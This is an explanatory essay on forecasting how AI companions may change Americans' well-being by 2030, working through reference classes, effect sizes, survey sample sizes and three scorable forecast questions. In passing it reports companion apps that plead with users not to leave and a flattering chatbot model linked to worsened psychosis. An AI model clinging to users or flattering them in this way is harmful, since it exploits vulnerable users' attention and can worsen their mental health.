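LEAP has not asked how companions will affect their users. Its closest survey, from June and July 2026, asked about life satisfaction worldwide under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. On the Gallup World Poll's ladder, where people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced. The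 same experts expected rapid progress to bring much longer lives and faster economic growth.

Their main reason was that the ladder average has barely moved in over a decade. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had shifted it much. This fits the finding from the social scientists' tournament that past data usually predict better than theory. A flat line in 2040 would therefore be very weak evidence about companions, since the average could stay steady even if they made many users unhappy.

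### Choosing a reference class

LEAP's experts chose different reference classes when they estimated adoption. One compared companions with Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily by 2021. Another compared them with therapy, which about a quarter of adults receive, and expected use to level off near that share. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the Facebook one gives a ceiling about twice as high.

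The choice of class matters even more for forecasts of harm. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben described a pattern that recurs with new media. Parents become alarmed, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from scratch. Before they finish, a newer technology becomes the main worry. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston judged more than half the children she studied to be severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Later generations worried about television and then about video games. A forecaster who classes AI companions with these panics will expect a false alarm.

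That inference has two problems. Orben's main complaint was that research keeps starting over and arrives too late to help, which doesn't show that every worry was groundless. The "false alarm" verdict also rests largely on averages, which can miss rare but severe harm.

Another possible reference class is products designed to hold attention, such as slot machines and feeds ranked by engagement. Companion apps that plead with users not to leave seem to belong in it. But people who assemble this class after the fact will tend to remember its harmful members. Newspapers print crosswords to bring readers back every day and television writers end episodes on cliffhangers, yet few people consider either a public health problem.

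Forecasters could average the estimates from the two classes. If the panic class implies a 10% chance of a measurable average harm and the attention class a 50% chance, equal weights give 30%. Putting 80% of the weight on the panic class gives 18%, and putting 80% on the attention class gives 42%. These numbers are invented, and the exercise mostly shows how much the answer depends on the weights.

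It may be better to use the reference classes for different questions. Slot machines leave most gamblers with small losses and ruin a minority, so they are a guide to how harm might be distributed, with most of it falling on a few heavy users. Radio and television are a better guide to how a new medium affects the average person when it reaches nearly everyone. Forecasters no longer need to rely on either class to estimate the size of the average effect, because there are now trials of companions themselves.

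### A worked forecast

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how much AI companions will change the average well-being of American adults by 2030. Evidence supports some of the illustrative inputs below, and others are guesses. The point is to see which ones matter.

For use, take the LEAP median of 15% of adults every day. For the effect on each user, take −0.1 standard deviations. This is towards the gloomy end. The year-long survey of Character.AI users implied about −0.06 or less, and the largest four-week trial with randomly assigned chatbot styles found no discernible effect on psychological or social health. The French trial did find harm, but it was large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. In the 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, Americans most often said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness or relationships, which is weak evidence in the same direction. Then:

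population effect = 0.15 × (−0.1) = −0.015 SD

Only very large surveys could reliably detect this effect of 0.015 SD. The *standard error* (the typical size of a chance difference) between two surveys of n people each is √(2/n) SD. With 10,000 people in each, it is 0.014 SD, about as large as the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each survey would need about 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.015)² people, or roughly 70,000.

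That compares a population in which 15% use companions with one in which nobody does. Since 6% already used them in 2025, surveys in 2025 and 2030 would capture only the effect of the nine-point increase, 0.009 SD, and would need nearly 200,000 people each to detect it. Real surveys are less sensitive than this calculation implies, because pollsters change their methods and reweight their samples.

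The result depends on both inputs in a simple way:

| Share of adults using daily | Effect of −0.05 SD per user | Effect of −0.1 SD per user | Effect of −0.2 SD per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −0.003 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| 15% | −0.008 | −0.015 | −0.030 |
| 30% | −0.015 | −0.030 | −0.060 |

Only the estimate in the bottom right corner, which combines the LEAP figure for 2040 with a large effect, reaches the size of the benefit individuals got from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election.

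A tiny shift in average loneliness can still affect many people. If 20% of adults score above some threshold for loneliness, a shift of 0.015 SD would raise the share to about 20.4%, or about 1.1 million more lonely people among roughly 265 million American adults. A minister could accurately describe the same forecast as negligible or as a million more lonely people.

Other causes will also change well-being. If answers on the Gallup ladder have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, the rise that LEAP's experts expect by 2040 is between 0.02 and 0.06 SD. Although this measure is known for hardly changing, the expected rise is larger than the total estimated effect of companions in 2030.

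#### People who never use one

So far the forecast assumes that nothing happens to the other 85%. Felton's argument about scale gives a reason to doubt this, and trials that assign individuals can't settle it. Suppose each non-user loses 0.02 SD, perhaps because friends are less available. The total becomes:

0.15 × (−0.1) + 0.85 × (−0.02) = −0.015 − 0.017 = −0.032 SD

More than half the harm now falls on people who don't use a companion, because there are so many of them. Detecting the total harm would take about 15,000 people in each survey, which is feasible.

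No study has measured the 0.02, and it could have the opposite sign. If companions take some pressure off exhausted carers or the one friend who always answers the phone, non-users might gain 0.02 SD. The total would then be +0.002, or practically zero. Whether the forecast shows any harm to the population therefore depends on the input with the least evidence. This is a good reason to run trials that offer companions to everyone in some places and nobody in others.

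#### Severe harm to a few users

Fifteen percent of 265 million adults is about 40 million daily users. Suppose one in 1,000 of them suffers serious harm in a year, a drop of 2 SD that would not otherwise have happened. That would harm 40,000 people but lower the population's average by only 0.15 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.0003 SD. The ministry would not detect a change that small with surveys of 70,000 people, however often it repeated them.

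Counting people who get much worse is more promising, but it also requires a large sample. If 2% of adults get much worse each year anyway, the harm would raise the rate among users to 2.1%. A trial would need about 315,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Only the companies have samples of this size. OpenAI already estimates how many users show signs of distress each week, and could in principle run such a comparison.

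Adding the 40,000 to the average and reporting one number would be a mistake, because the 40,000 is a separate forecast. It depends on its own input, a rate of one in 1,000, which could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At one in 10,000, the figure is 4,000 people.

#### Products that change

The companions of 2030 will not be those in the trials. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they affect users as assumed, at −0.1 SD. Give a 25% chance to better products that encourage people to see their friends, at +0.05, and a 25% chance to worse ones that cling, at −0.25. The average is still −0.1:

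0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × (−0.25) = −0.1

If 15% of adults use companions in every case, the population effect still averages −0.015 SD, but it could now range from about +0.008 to −0.038 SD.

However, use and harm may not be independent, because clingy products may attract or keep more users. Suppose 25% of adults use companions if the products are clingy, 10% if they send people back to their friends, and 15% if nothing changes. The average population effect is then about −0.022 SD, almost 50% larger than if use and harm were independent, even though no product is more harmful to an individual user. A forecaster who multiplies the typical share of users by the typical effect will miss this increase.

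The forecast is a fall in well-being of roughly 0.02 SD, with a plausible range from a slight rise to a fall of about 0.06 SD. An ordinary national survey is unlikely to detect an effect this small by 2030. If a national survey does show a large fall in well-being in 2030, something other than companions is the likelier cause, unless other evidence points to them.

### Three questions that someone could score

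Since the overall effect is hard to observe, it makes more sense to forecast things people can count. The probabilities below are judgments based on the evidence so far, and readers who disagree can write down their own now.

1. In the first national poll of 2030 that repeats AP-NORC's 2025 question, at least 15% of US adults will report using AI for companionship every day. Probability: 30%.
2. The first randomised trial with at least 5,000 participants and at least three months of assigned daily conversation with a companion, published between January 2027 and December 2029, will find the companion group lonelier than the control group by at least 0.1 SD. Probability: 15%.
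3. A repeat of the Vanderbilt search of psychiatric notes, covering patients seen in 2027 and 2028 and published by the end of 2030, will find at least 100 patients whose chatbot use seems to have worsened their psychosis. Probability: 25%.

If nobody runs the poll, trial or search, the question is cancelled and earns no score.

If nothing changes, the answer to the first question will be 6%. The 30% probability given for that question is below the 50% that LEAP's median implies, because Pew's figures suggest a lower starting point and because the question's wording is fixed, so a broader definition can't raise the result. If the same poll finds 10% or more in 2027, the probability should rise to about 50%. If it still finds 6%, the probability should fall to about 10%. Verasight's finding that 8% of adults call themselves frequent users of companion apps shouldn't change the probability,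 since that poll asked a different question.

For the second, the evidence mostly points to effects smaller than 0.1 SD, but the existing trials are short. The most useful new evidence would be a follow-up of the French participants. If those who had talked to AI were still lonelier than the others a year later, and by more than at the end of the trial, a forecast of 30% would be more sensible. If the difference had disappeared, 5% would be more sensible. A trial of a companion built for a well-being programme would meet the conditions but would be weaker evidence about the products most people use, so the forecaster should state beforehand whether it counts. This forecast counts it, because allowing exceptions later would make the forecast much easier to defend and much less informative.

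The third question adds a number that a health service can use, which Østergaard's warning lacked. Of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, 24 came in the roughly two years after GPT-4o's release, so "no change" means about 24 cases across 2027 and 2028, and 100 would be about four times as many. More people now use chatbots, and more clinicians know to ask about them. If the hospital starts asking every psychiatric patient about chatbot use, the probability should rise to perhaps 60%, even though patients would be no sicker. A rise without such a change would be more worrying, as would a rise after the release of a more flattering model, particularly if cases fell again once that model was withdrawn.

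If none of the three events happens, these probabilities will have an average Brier score of 0.06. If all three happen, the average will be 0.59, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.
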